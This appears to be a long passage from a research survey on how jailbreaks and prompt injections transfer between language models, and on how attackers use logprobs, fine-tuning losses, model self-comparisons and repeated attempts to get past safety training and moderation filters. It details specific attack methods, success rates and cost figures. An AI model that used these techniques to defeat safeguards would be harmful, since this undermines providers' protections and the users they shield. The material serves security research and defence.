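To compare two models, the team used only harmless prompts, which kept refusals out of the measurement. They ran 10,000 ordinary instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, about four fifths of the way through the layers. They then linked every prompt to the 100 others with the closest activations. The links form a graph G for one model and G′ for the other, and the models' similarity is the number of links the graphs share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

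similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

Suppose there are three prompts, which ask for a pear tart recipe, a plum cake recipe and a poem about pears, and two models each link every prompt to its nearest neighbour. Both models link the tart to the cake and the cake to the tart. One model links the poem to the tart, while the other links it to the cake. Each graph has three links. The graphs share two links and contain four different links in total, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

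The researchers next measured how well an input's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They used a standard score, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that fails on the target. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs of source and target. The team averaged the scores for the two directions, which left 190 pairs.

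The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair scored low on this measure, although some dissimilar pairs scored high. The relation between similarity and score was considerably tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. High similarity therefore seems sufficient, but not necessary, for strong jailbreaks to transfer.

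The score describes which inputs transfer, not how many. A target can score close to 1 even if only 50 of the 10,329 inputs work on it, as long as those 50 were the strongest on the source. Models in the same family also tend to share training data, and developers often distil the small ones from the large ones, so the correlation alone can't separate the effect of similarity from that of common origin.

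### Making one model more like another

Angell and colleagues used distillation to test for a causal effect. In three experiments, they trained a model from one family to imitate a model from another, using only the other model's replies to harmless requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the largest pair, where Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

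In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated. This held for both the fixed collection of inputs and new suffixes optimized on the imitator. The experiment is close to the test Zou and colleagues had proposed, though with open models as the targets.

The targets didn't change, and the imitators never saw how a target answers a harmful request, so the improvement in transfer must have come from the targets' harmless replies. This is good evidence that jailbreaks exploit something broader than the details of one model's refusal training. The evidence that the measured similarity caused the improvement is weaker, because transfer did not track similarity closely during training. This is perhaps because the measure covers only one layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model.

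### Which suffixes carry over

The similarity between two models can't explain why one suffix transfers between them and another doesn't, because it is the same for both suffixes. Ball and colleagues found that how far a suffix pushes a model's activations away from the refusal direction is usually the best predictor of whether it will transfer from one request to another on the same model. They also measured how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to that direction.

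Suppose a toy model's activations each consist of two numbers, and the refusal direction runs along the first axis. If adding a suffix to a request changes its activation from (5, 1) to (2, 3), the push (the drop along the refusal direction) is 3 and the sideways shift (the change along the other axis) is 2.

When considered alone, a larger sideways shift was associated with more success in all four of the team's models. When the team also accounted for the push and the request's initial alignment with the refusal direction, a larger shift was associated with slightly higher success in two models and lower success in the other two, so its role is unclear. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but worked on other requests.

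Ball and colleagues examined transfer between one pair of models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion. Llama's suffixes worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. For transfer from Llama to Qwen, a push one standard deviation larger was associated with nearly four times the odds of success. The relationship was similar for Qwen's own suffixes, but steeper. For transfer from Qwen to Llama, too few suffixes worked for the analysis to find a significant pattern. A transferred suffix may well suppress refusal in the same way on both models, but one pair is limited evidence for that.

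### Attacks that do not transfer

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on a model's raw input, such as added text, with attacks that directly alter the numbers inside the model. They found that the second kind mostly doesn't work on other models, though one might expect it to if models share representations. An API customer can't alter a model's internal numbers, but the comparison helps to explain what models share.

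The team began with a proof for a simple case. A model turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second model stores the same information in rotated coordinates and has weights rotated to match, so it gives the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore affects both models' outputs equally, but making the same change to their internal numbers can affect them differently.

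For example, say the first model represents the word "pear" as (2, 0) and outputs the first number, while the second represents it as (0, 2) and outputs the second number. Both output 2. Adding (−3, 0) to each representation changes the first model's output to −1 but leaves the second's at 2.

When the rotation is random, the change is as likely to help the second model as to harm it, and its average effect is zero. The effect is typically 1/√H as large as on the first model, where H is the number of coordinates, so with 4,096 coordinates it is 1/64 as large.

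This is compatible with what Angell and colleagues found. Their measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, and a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the two models in the proof would have a similarity of 1. Text transfers between them because each model converts it into its own coordinates, which doesn't happen when the input is a list of internal numbers.

Experiments on real networks broadly agreed with the proof:

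- The team trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other copies as on the ones attacked, while changes to the internal layers mostly failed elsewhere.
- In eight language models, the team optimized lists of numbers that enter the network in place of tokens. These rarely worked on any model but the one attacked, although success varied a lot from run to run even there.
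- Such attacks did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model, saved while the team fine-tuned it on three datasets. On a scale where 1 means that two activations point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated, these versions scored above 0.9, and independently developed models scored below 0.05.

The distinction also helps explain why images optimized to jailbreak one vision-language model hardly ever work on another, even though adversarial images transfer well between ordinary classifiers. Schaeffer and colleagues and, independently, Rando and colleagues reported this in 2024. Many vision-language models pass images through a trained adapter, which converts them into the kind of numbers the language model uses. Gupta and colleagues found that each adapter arranges those numbers differently, so an adversarial image behaves like an attack on internal representations. When they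 attacked the representations that come out of the adapter, the attacks did transfer.

Text suffixes optimized on two vision-language models at a time had success rates from 0% to 100% on 14 others. They tended to work better on models built on the same language model as the source models.

### The same training, run twice

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of pretraining data from that of chance in small, 1-billion-parameter models. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they took three pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. From each run, they made two safety-trained models using the same examples in different orders, for a total of 150 models.

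Every model then answered 3,212 published jailbreak prompts 20 times each. The team recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt and correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise. They also looked at "reliable" prompts, which here means those that a model fails to refuse at least nine times in ten.

| What two models share besides safety training | Correlation | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model |
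|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Changing the pretraining run made far more difference than also changing the data. Even models from runs repeated with the same seed correlated at only 0.844 with one another, apparently because tiny numerical differences in the hardware's calculations add up over long training.

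Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on a model was still the best in 67% of comparisons after new safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

A correlation of about 0.8 is still high, so separately trained models broadly agree on which prompts are dangerous. Much of the agreement comes from templates that work on almost everything and requests that models seldom refuse. When Chang and colleagues removed these two effects from a subset of the prompts, the difference in correlation between models from the same run and models that shared only their data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. An attack's general strength seems to transfer best. Whether a particular template works with a particular request depends much more on the individual model.

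The 0.779 may overstate how much unrelated models have in common, since all the models in the main comparison had the same safety training. The prompts were also ready-made, and a suffix optimized against a single model could depend more on that model's quirks. The automated judge missed many refusals, so its labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, while an audit of them suggested 28%. But human labels for four of the models showed the same difference between runs, so judge errors probably don't explain that difference. Nobody has repeated the experiment on models close in size to commercial ones.

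### From open models to commercial ones

Two studies from 2026 measured how well attacks transfer from an open surrogate model to closed models through their APIs. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took the 40 attacks that had received the highest harm score on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and sent them unchanged to five closed models. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) transferred two sets of attacks from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

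| Surrogate | Closed target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o mini | 90.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |

Attacks clearly still transferred to strong closed models after the suffixes of 2023. The two studies' rates are hard to compare because the gpt-oss attacks were only the best ones, while the Qwen figures are averages over two complete sets.

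With only 40 attacks, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 55% to 82% for GPT-5 and 9% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.7, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The absolute rates are less certain because the surrogate also served as the judge, so the selection favoured attacks whose replies this judge tends to score highly. If only the highest harm score counts, the rate falls to 17.5% for GPT-5 and 7.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

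In the Qwen experiment, attacks succeeded 41% to 61% of the time on the open targets in the main comparison, well above the rates on the closed ones. Part of that success came from the starting prompts, which were already jailbreaks and worked 16% to 35% of the time on the same open models before any optimization. Wu and colleagues listed filters, model size and differences in safety training as possible reasons for the lower rates on closed models, but did not test them separately.

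Their results also complicate the link between strength and transfer, because the set of attacks that worked better on the surrogate did worse on every other model. Angell and colleagues' finding concerns a fixed collection of inputs and may not hold for inputs that a search has fitted closely to one model. Zou and colleagues saw transfer decline late in their own search, which is consistent with this.

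Attacks may transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction. In *ContextualJailbreak*, attacks found on gpt-oss-120b worked 72% of the time on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but attacks found on gpt-oss-20b worked only 24% of the time on gpt-oss-120b. Model size doesn't fully explain this, because attacks found on a 70-billion-parameter Llama worked only 8% of the time on gpt-oss-20b.

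Handwritten attacks show the same asymmetry. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models transferred at rates of 44% to 81%, while those from vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. A measure of similarity that is the same in both directions can't explain this difference. A plausible reason is that an attack that works on a robust model has already passed a harder test, so an attacker would learn more from a surrogate that is difficult to break.

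Results on open models let outsiders predict fairly confidently that some attacks will work on a closed model, but not how many. The same 40 attacks had success rates between 15% and 90%, depending on the target. Outsiders also can't calculate how similar a closed model is to their surrogate, because the measure requires the closed model's activations. They test a whole service, including any filters and recent patches, so a low success rate might reflect a robust model or a weak model behind a good filter. Even a low rate can be useful to an attacker, since an input that partly works can be the starting point for a search guided by the target's replies.

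## How much do a service's replies give away?

An attacker who searches on the target itself doesn't need a surrogate that resembles it, but has to send the target many trial inputs. The number depends largely on what the attacker learns from each reply.

### Searching without a gradient

Suppose a coin lies under one of 1,024 flowerpots, and someone who knows where it is will answer questions. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possible pots, so finding the coin for certain takes at least 10 answers (2¹⁰ = 1,024). An answer with eight possible levels can at best cut the number to an eighth. Three such answers distinguish only 8³ = 512 pots, so the search takes at least four. In general, finding one of N options from replies with L levels takes at least log N / log L replies, rounded up.

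Reaching that minimum requires questions that divide the pots evenly, and an attacker usually can't ask those. An attacker who can only submit an input and see whether it works is like someone lifting one pot at a time, which takes about 512 tries on average. Nearly every reply is an expected "no", and the first reply carries about a hundredth of the information in an answer that is equally likely to be yes or no.

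A padlock with five dials and four positions on each has 1,024 combinations. If it only opens or stays shut, finding the right combination takes about 512 tries on average. If a display showed how many dials were right, 11 readings would always be enough, one at the start and at most two more for each dial. If a light came on whenever a new setting had more dials right than the best one so far, the search would take at most 15 comparisons, because each dial has three other positions to try.

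Suppose a combination lock has a light that shows partial progress. The light gives only a yes or a no, as does the lock by opening or staying shut, but it helps far more because the searcher can set one dial at a time. If the reply is the same for every wrong setting, the searcher has no reason to prefer one wrong setting to another.

Attackers can change a few tokens at a time and keep the changes that seem to help, a method researchers call hill climbing. The effect of each token depends on the others, so a change that helps now may get in the way later.

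Losing the gradient hurts an attack less than one might expect, because the gradient only serves to shortlist changes for testing. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a more efficient version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient that needed about half as many queries as the original on a small open model. With the gradient removed entirely, it still beat the original by about 30%.

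### What attackers did with logprobs

A logprob is a finely graded reply, so an attacker can use it to measure how close an attempt came, not just whether it worked. Hayase and colleagues used logprobs to make a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo produce exact strings chosen in advance. This is harder than a jailbreak, where the model can comply in its own words. When they tried the same task on open models, none of the inputs developed only on a surrogate model succeeded.

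The attack used a small open model to shortlist changes, but it chose which ones to keep using the target's logprobs. It got the target to output 79.6% of 574 harmful strings with at most 10 cents' worth of queries per string, and 86.0% with 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80.

The search's success depended heavily on its starting input. For 28% of the strings, that input worked before the search changed anything. When the team started from random tokens instead, the attack succeeded on only two of 20 strings.

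Noise was a smaller problem. Services don't return the same logprobs every time, but 1,000 readings of the loss for one fixed input and target had a standard deviation of only 0.068. The losses of the best and worst inputs kept by the search usually differed by at least 3. About 90% of the finished inputs worked again on a second try.

The same team attacked OpenAI's moderation service, which gave each text a score between 0 and 1 for several kinds of harmful content. They used 20 harmful strings to search for a single suffix that would lower the scores of any text. After 2,000 free requests, they had a suffix that got 99.2% of 554 other strings past the service. About a third of the strings in the full set had passed without any suffix, but the suffix evidently worked on nearly all of the rest. A search gets much less information from a guard that reports only whether it blocked a text.

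Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, combined a handwritten prompt with a search for a suffix, keeping random changes that raised the logprob of a compliant first word. They reported success on all 50 of their harmful requests for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4. The handwritten prompt was enough by itself on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that result doesn't show whether logprobs help an attacker. GPT-4o also required the search, which could run for up to 10,000 steps and restart if it failed.

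Andriushchenko and colleagues also reported 100% success on several Claude models, which returned no logprobs. For most of these, they used a feature of Anthropic's API that let customers write the beginning of the model's reply. This exploits the weakness that Qi and colleagues traced to shallow safety training, and it requires no search. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they reused an input from their attack on GPT-4 Turbo. The judge produced many false positives on Claude 2.1, so at least that result is too high. Withholding logprobs still did not protect these models from someone who adapted the attack to each of them.

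Logprobs have remained useful to attackers where services still return them. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 75.2% and 59.5% against GPT-3.5 Turbo on two sets of requests, compared with 52.8% and 35.0% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It also reports an improvement on GPT-4o, but both models are old.

### What providers still return

OpenAI began restricting logprobs before these attacks were published. Around September 2023, it stopped returning them for text in the prompt, so customers could no longer supply a chosen output and see its probability. Hayase and colleagues reconstructed the missing logprobs, at a higher cost, using a feature that let customers make chosen tokens more likely. In March 2024, OpenAI changed the API so that this feature no longer affected which logprobs it returned. A slower workaround still existed in May 2024,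 but it would have made the attack much more expensive.

Access has since become patchier. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what recent closed models return:

| Model | Logprobs per token |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 |
| o1 and GPT-5 | None |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Up to 5, in some configurations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
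| All Claude models | None |

Google stopped returning logprobs for some newer Gemini models less than a year after announcing the feature on Vertex AI, its platform for businesses. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented logprobs that July as a way for developers to see which alternatives the model had considered. By April 2026, users on Google's developer forum were asking *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* Preview versions of both models had returned logprobs until the day of the first post. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post by the user J_Kvt, reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. A reply to that post said that Google had made the change on purpose for the Gemini 3 series.

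Users have had mixed results requesting logprobs from OpenAI's newer models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, they report that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token, but requests for several alternatives caused server errors. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, more than the limit in Hsiao's table. Requests to other models in the GPT-5 series failed with a message that reasoning models don't support logprobs.

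Published limits can therefore be misleading. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) surveys the documentation of several services and finds a maximum of 20 for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but notes that some reasoning models may not allow it. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* also warns that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter. In October 2026, that page still listed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 beside GPT-6 Astra, so customers could keep using older models with more informative replies.

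Logprobs are also easy to get from many smaller providers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 23% returned between 5 and 20 logprobs per token. Many of these were open models, whose logprobs anyone can calculate by downloading the weights. The group also included every available model from xAI and several from OpenAI whose weights an attacker can't download.

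Stopping these attacks is only one possible reason for the restrictions. Chauvin and colleagues point to earlier work that used logprobs to recover hidden prompts and to extract part of a closed model's internal structure. A provider might want to prevent either.

### What honest users lose

Logprobs let outsiders check whether a provider has changed a model without announcing it. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the same one-letter prompt, asked for a single token in reply and compared the average logprobs over time. In tests on five small models, this method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year. The cheaper of two existing methods would cost $146 a year and was worse at telling altered models from the originals. The team monitored 189 services this way for more than four months. The method can't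 be used on services that return only text.

Withholding probabilities also limits safety research. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) examines how much an agent's choice of action depends on parts of its input that should have no influence. The full audit needs the probability of a specified action, which closed services don't provide. A rougher version worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the other closed services the researchers tried returned no usable logprobs.

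Losing logprobs may matter less for ordinary evaluation. Developers often have one model grade another's output, and many have used logprobs to make the grades finer. Hsiao found that a carefully worded request for the model's confidence has become a better substitute. Among OpenAI's flagship models, stated confidence now holds up better than logprobs on subjective tasks. It can't replace logprobs in Chauvin's monitoring, which depends on differences far too small for a model to put into words.

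### A leak through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning services report a loss, which gave attackers another graded reply at a time when providers were restricting logprobs. Customers supply inputs and desired outputs, and training uses the loss on them to adjust the weights. If the adjustment is so small that the model hardly changes, the reported loss is close to the original model's. An attacker can therefore choose an output and learn roughly how likely the model is to produce it, even if that output would never appear among the model's 20 most likely tokens.

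Google didn't document how it calculated the loss for Gemini. Labunets and colleagues compared the reported figures with average logprobs from Vertex AI, on the assumption that both services ran the same model, and inferred that

reported loss ≈ K(x) + loss(y given x)

where K(x) is an unknown amount that depends on the input x but not on the output y. They suspected that the service also counted the loss of the input itself, though they couldn't confirm it.

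K(x) causes problems for an attacker because the attack changes x, and K can change with it. In the pear example, a better wording lowers the loss of "ripe yellow pear" from 3.91 to 3.22. If K is 2.0 for the old wording and 2.1 for the new one, the reported figure falls from 5.91 to 5.32, which correctly shows an improvement. If K is instead 2.9 for the new wording, the reported figure rises to 6.12, and the attacker rejects a change that would have helped.

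For long outputs, the differences in loss are usually large enough to outweigh K, and the reported figures tracked the logprobs almost perfectly. To test short outputs, which are harder, the team made ten slightly different versions of a simple question and picked the one with the lowest reported loss for the correct answer. In 100 repetitions for each of three questions, their pick was usually among the best few according to the logprobs, though not always the best. A noisy signal can still guide a search, which only needs to choose better than chance at most steps.

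The service also shuffled the training examples, so the losses came back in a different order. But it used the same shuffle for every job of a given size, and the team could reconstruct the order with 7% to 8% of positions wrong.

They used the losses to strengthen 40 handwritten prompt injections from a public benchmark, adding optimized tokens before and after each one. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses. GPT-4o judged the replies according to stricter criteria than the benchmark's own, so that a reply that mentioned the injected instruction didn't count as a success. The success rates, in per cent, were:

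| Input | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten injection | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| After a search guided by random numbers | 43.8 | 61.3 |
| After a search guided by the reported loss | 65.3 | 82.0 |

The loss therefore accounts for about half of the improvement over the handwritten injections, 21.5 of 37.8 points on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 20.7 of 39.5 on Gemini 1.0 Pro. The rest came from trying many variants and keeping whichever scored best. The control makes this one of the more convincing experiments on search by queries, because it isolates how much the loss helps beyond repeated attempts.

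Even after the search, injections that tried to send the user to a fake password page worked in only 10% to 20% of cases. The finished inputs also worked more than 80% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. Inputs from the random search did too, so the loss seems to have contributed little there.

The attack was slow but cheap. Each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs, or about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google didn't charge for fine-tuning at the time, and the replies needed for scoring cost less than $10 in total.

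### Google's fix and its price

In April 2025, after the report by Labunets and colleagues, Google set a minimum size for the training adjustment, so customers could no longer leave the model practically unchanged. It also required batches of at least four examples, with one loss for each batch.

A loss averaged over several items is much less useful to an attacker than a separate loss for each. Suppose four items have losses of 3.91, 5.20, 2.75 and 4.10, for an average of 3.99. If the first falls by 0.69, the average falls by only 0.17, to 3.82. A fall of 0.69 in any of the others would give the same average, so the attacker can't trace the improvement to a particular item. Noise can also hide a change of 0.17 more easily than one of 0.69.

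These limits give honest developers less control over fine-tuning. The best size of adjustment depends on the size of the dataset, and small adjustments often make training more stable. Developers also use the loss to see whether training is working, so a provider can't simply hide it. Labunets and colleagues argue that such limits are unlikely to work as a general remedy because they make fine-tuning less useful. They didn't measure how much less useful, and few developers may need adjustments as small as the attack required.

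The alternatives the team considered also have weaknesses. A new shuffle for every job would slow the attack but not stop it. A provider could scan the training data for harmful content, but customers can encode their data, and an injection that asks for a wrong summary doesn't look harmful. In April 2025, some other companies' fine-tuning limits did not obviously rule out a similar attack, though the team demonstrated it only on Gemini. OpenAI had introduced its own minimum adjustment around January 2025, before the team reported anything to it.

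### Asking the target to compare

An attacker who receives only text can use another model to score the replies, but the scores may not reflect what would work on the target. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, got guidance from the target itself instead.

In one test, asking a model to rate its own confidence didn't work as a substitute for seeing its true scores. Researchers gradually altered a picture of a dog to make an open Qwen model less sure that it contained a dog, using the true scores to guide the changes. At each step, they also asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, and nearly all of its answers were 0, 5 or 95. A scale with a hundred levels could in principle reveal a lot, but a rating that stays at 95 while the true score moves doesn't show an attacker whether a change helped.

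Comparisons worked much better. The team showed the model two versions of an input and asked which was closer to the goal. When they checked the answers against the true scores, the model rarely preferred the worse version, and only when their scores were close. It more often failed to recognize an improvement, which slows the search but doesn't misdirect it. Models also tended to treat a comparison as harmless, while they often refused to rate a jailbreak.

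Poor confidence ratings may be specific to particular models and wordings. Hsiao found that warning a model about overconfidence and having it argue both sides made its stated confidence more accurate in all ten closed models he tested, and that newer models could do this without their verdicts becoming less accurate. He studied the grading of summaries and factual claims, not tiny changes to a single input, so his results don't contradict Zhang's. But they suggest that a provider shouldn't count on ratings staying uninformative.

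### Results on images

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 57 photographs that all of their models had recognized correctly. An attack succeeded if the model denied that the altered photograph contained its subject. The team compared up to 1,000 queries to the target, images developed on open surrogates, and a combination in which the search started from the transferred image. The success rates were, in per cent:

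| Model | Queries only | Transfer only | Transfer, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 5.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.0 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.4 | 75.5 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3 | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1 | 63.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8 | 92.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1 | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6 | 35.1 | 59.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
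| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3 | 31.6 | 64.9 |

Queries alone did worse than transfer on every model except Claude Haiku 3.5. They helped mainly by improving images that had not quite transferred. For GPT-5 mini, queries added five successes to the 41 from transfer alone. For Claude Opus 4, they added 19 to the 18 from transfer, and the combined rate of 64.9% is higher than the sum of the rates for transfer alone and queries alone. A transferred image that fails may still be close to working, which gives the search a much better starting point than the original photograph.

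The attacks transferred particularly well to OpenAI's models. The team suspects that these models process images much as CLIP does, the family of open models used as surrogates.

### Are abler models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this method because they are better at comparing inputs. Their Qwen results are consistent with this, as success by queries alone rose from 5.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 47.4% for the 72-billion-parameter model. The smallest model always chose the first of the two images, even when the researchers swapped them, so its answers contained no information. An attack designed to make the model identify a particular wrong object failed on all the Qwen and Llama models but had some success on stronger ones.

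The other families don't show the same pattern. Results for the two Llama models differ by one photograph. Claude Haiku 3.5, the least capable of the three Claude models, was the easiest to attack with queries alone. Attacks on it succeeded for 45.6% of the 57 photographs, compared with 14.0% for Sonnet 3.7 and 26.3% for Opus 4. The gap between Haiku and Sonnet is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 mini was also harder to attack than the older GPT-4o mini, but that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

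It seems more likely that the attack requires a model with some minimum ability to compare, and that beyond this point other differences between models matter more. A more capable model may guide the search better but also be harder to fool. Running the same search twice on open models, guided once by the model's comparisons and once by its true scores, could separate these effects. If a larger model is easier to attack only when its comparisons guide the search, the cause is its better comparisons.

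### Results on text

The comparisons also guided searches for text. In 56 prompt injection tests, an attack succeeded if the model carried out the injected action, such as sending an email. Zhang and colleagues report these success rates, in per cent:

| Model | Before the search | Guided by logprobs | Guided by comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.1 | 61.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
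| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 76.8 | 75.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6 | Not available | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8 | Not available | 62.5 |

For each of the two OpenAI models, the results with logprobs and with comparisons differ by about one test, so withholding logprobs would have made little difference to this attacker. The rates are harder to compare across models, because the team varied the injections and gave a defensive system prompt only to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5.

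The jailbreak results look even stronger. With up to 200 queries for each of 50 harmful requests, the success rate reached 100% on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 3.5. It rose from 28% to 98% on GPT-4.1 mini and from 0% to 40% on Claude Sonnet 4. Using logprobs instead of comparisons reached only 56% on GPT-4.1 mini. The team's explanation is that searching for a compliant first word triggers the model's defences, while a comparison doesn't.

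It is hard to say how much of this success comes from the comparisons. The attack on GPT-4.1 mini took about five queries on average, and five yes-or-no answers can single out at most one option in 32, so the search must have started very close to inputs that work. It started from the handwritten prompts of Andriushchenko and colleagues, and random changes alone might have been enough in many cases. Zhang's baselines, the unoptimized attack and the search guided by logprobs, don't test this possibility. A control like the random numbers in the Gemini experiment would test it. The judges were also fairly small models and may have accepted some replies that were no real help.

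The comparisons probably mattered more on Claude Sonnet 4, where the search took about 79 queries on average. That model was also much harder to jailbreak than the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, which again doesn't fit the idea that more capable models are easier to jailbreak.

A provider can't withdraw comparisons, which are ordinary text, as easily as it can withdraw logprobs. It could train a model to refuse comparisons that would guide an attack, and GPT-4o mini already refused them consistently when the goal was a jailbreak. But comparing two prompts is a normal task for developers, and a request to compare two versions of a photograph shows little sign of an attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers could instead look for the long series of nearly identical queries that a search produces.

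## How does success grow with attempts, money and automation?

An attacker doesn't have to learn anything from a refusal to gain from trying again. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives the formula used earlier for repeated sampling:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success, because the chance that they all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

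If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. At one cent per attempt, getting a useful reply to a request costs about $1 when p = 0.01 and about $100 when p = 0.0001. The attacker also needs a judge to pick out the useful reply from the refusals, which adds to the cost. Safety training that makes p ten times smaller makes this attack ten times more expensive, but still possible.

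The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that part of their experiment broke this rule because they had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with sampling randomness turned off, which amounted to a single attempt. They recommend counting how many replies differ before treating them as separate attempts.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

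Test sets mix easy and hard requests, and this makes the average success rate rise more slowly. Suppose half of the requests have p = 0.01 and the other half have p = 0.0001. The chances of at least one success, in per cent, are:

| Attempts per request | Easier half | Harder half | Average | If every request had the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 1.0 | 32.2 | 39.7 |
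| 1,000 | 100.0 | 9.5 | 54.8 | 99.4 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 63.2 | 81.6 | 100.0 |

The first 100 attempts break most of the easier requests. Further gains come from the harder ones, and raising the average success rate from 32% to 82% takes a hundred times as many attempts.

Real defences can differ in the same way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested two defences on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. The first defence stopped 99.8% of the attempts and the second stopped 95.6%, but the attacker got at least one harmful reply to 12 requests against the first and to 10 against the second. The successes against the second defence all fell on the same ten requests, at roughly 44 each. If they had been spread evenly, the attacker would have succeeded on about 99 of the 100 requests. An attacker needs only one success per request, and the 20 or so successes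 against the first defence were spread over 12 requests.

### Best-of-N and the power law

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the letters and capitalization of a request, sent it, and repeated this until they got a harmful reply or reached 10,000 attempts. This attack needs only text replies. They used 159 requests and checked by hand every reply that their automated judge flagged.

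On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sending the unaltered request once worked 0.6% of the time. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 attempts per request and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, it was 50% with 100 attempts, in a run that cost $9, and 89% with 10,000. These models are long out of date, but researchers have continued to study how success grows with the number of attempts.

If all requests had been equally hard, 41% after 100 attempts would have meant 99.5% after 1,000. The team found that the success rate rose much more slowly, roughly following a power law:

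−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

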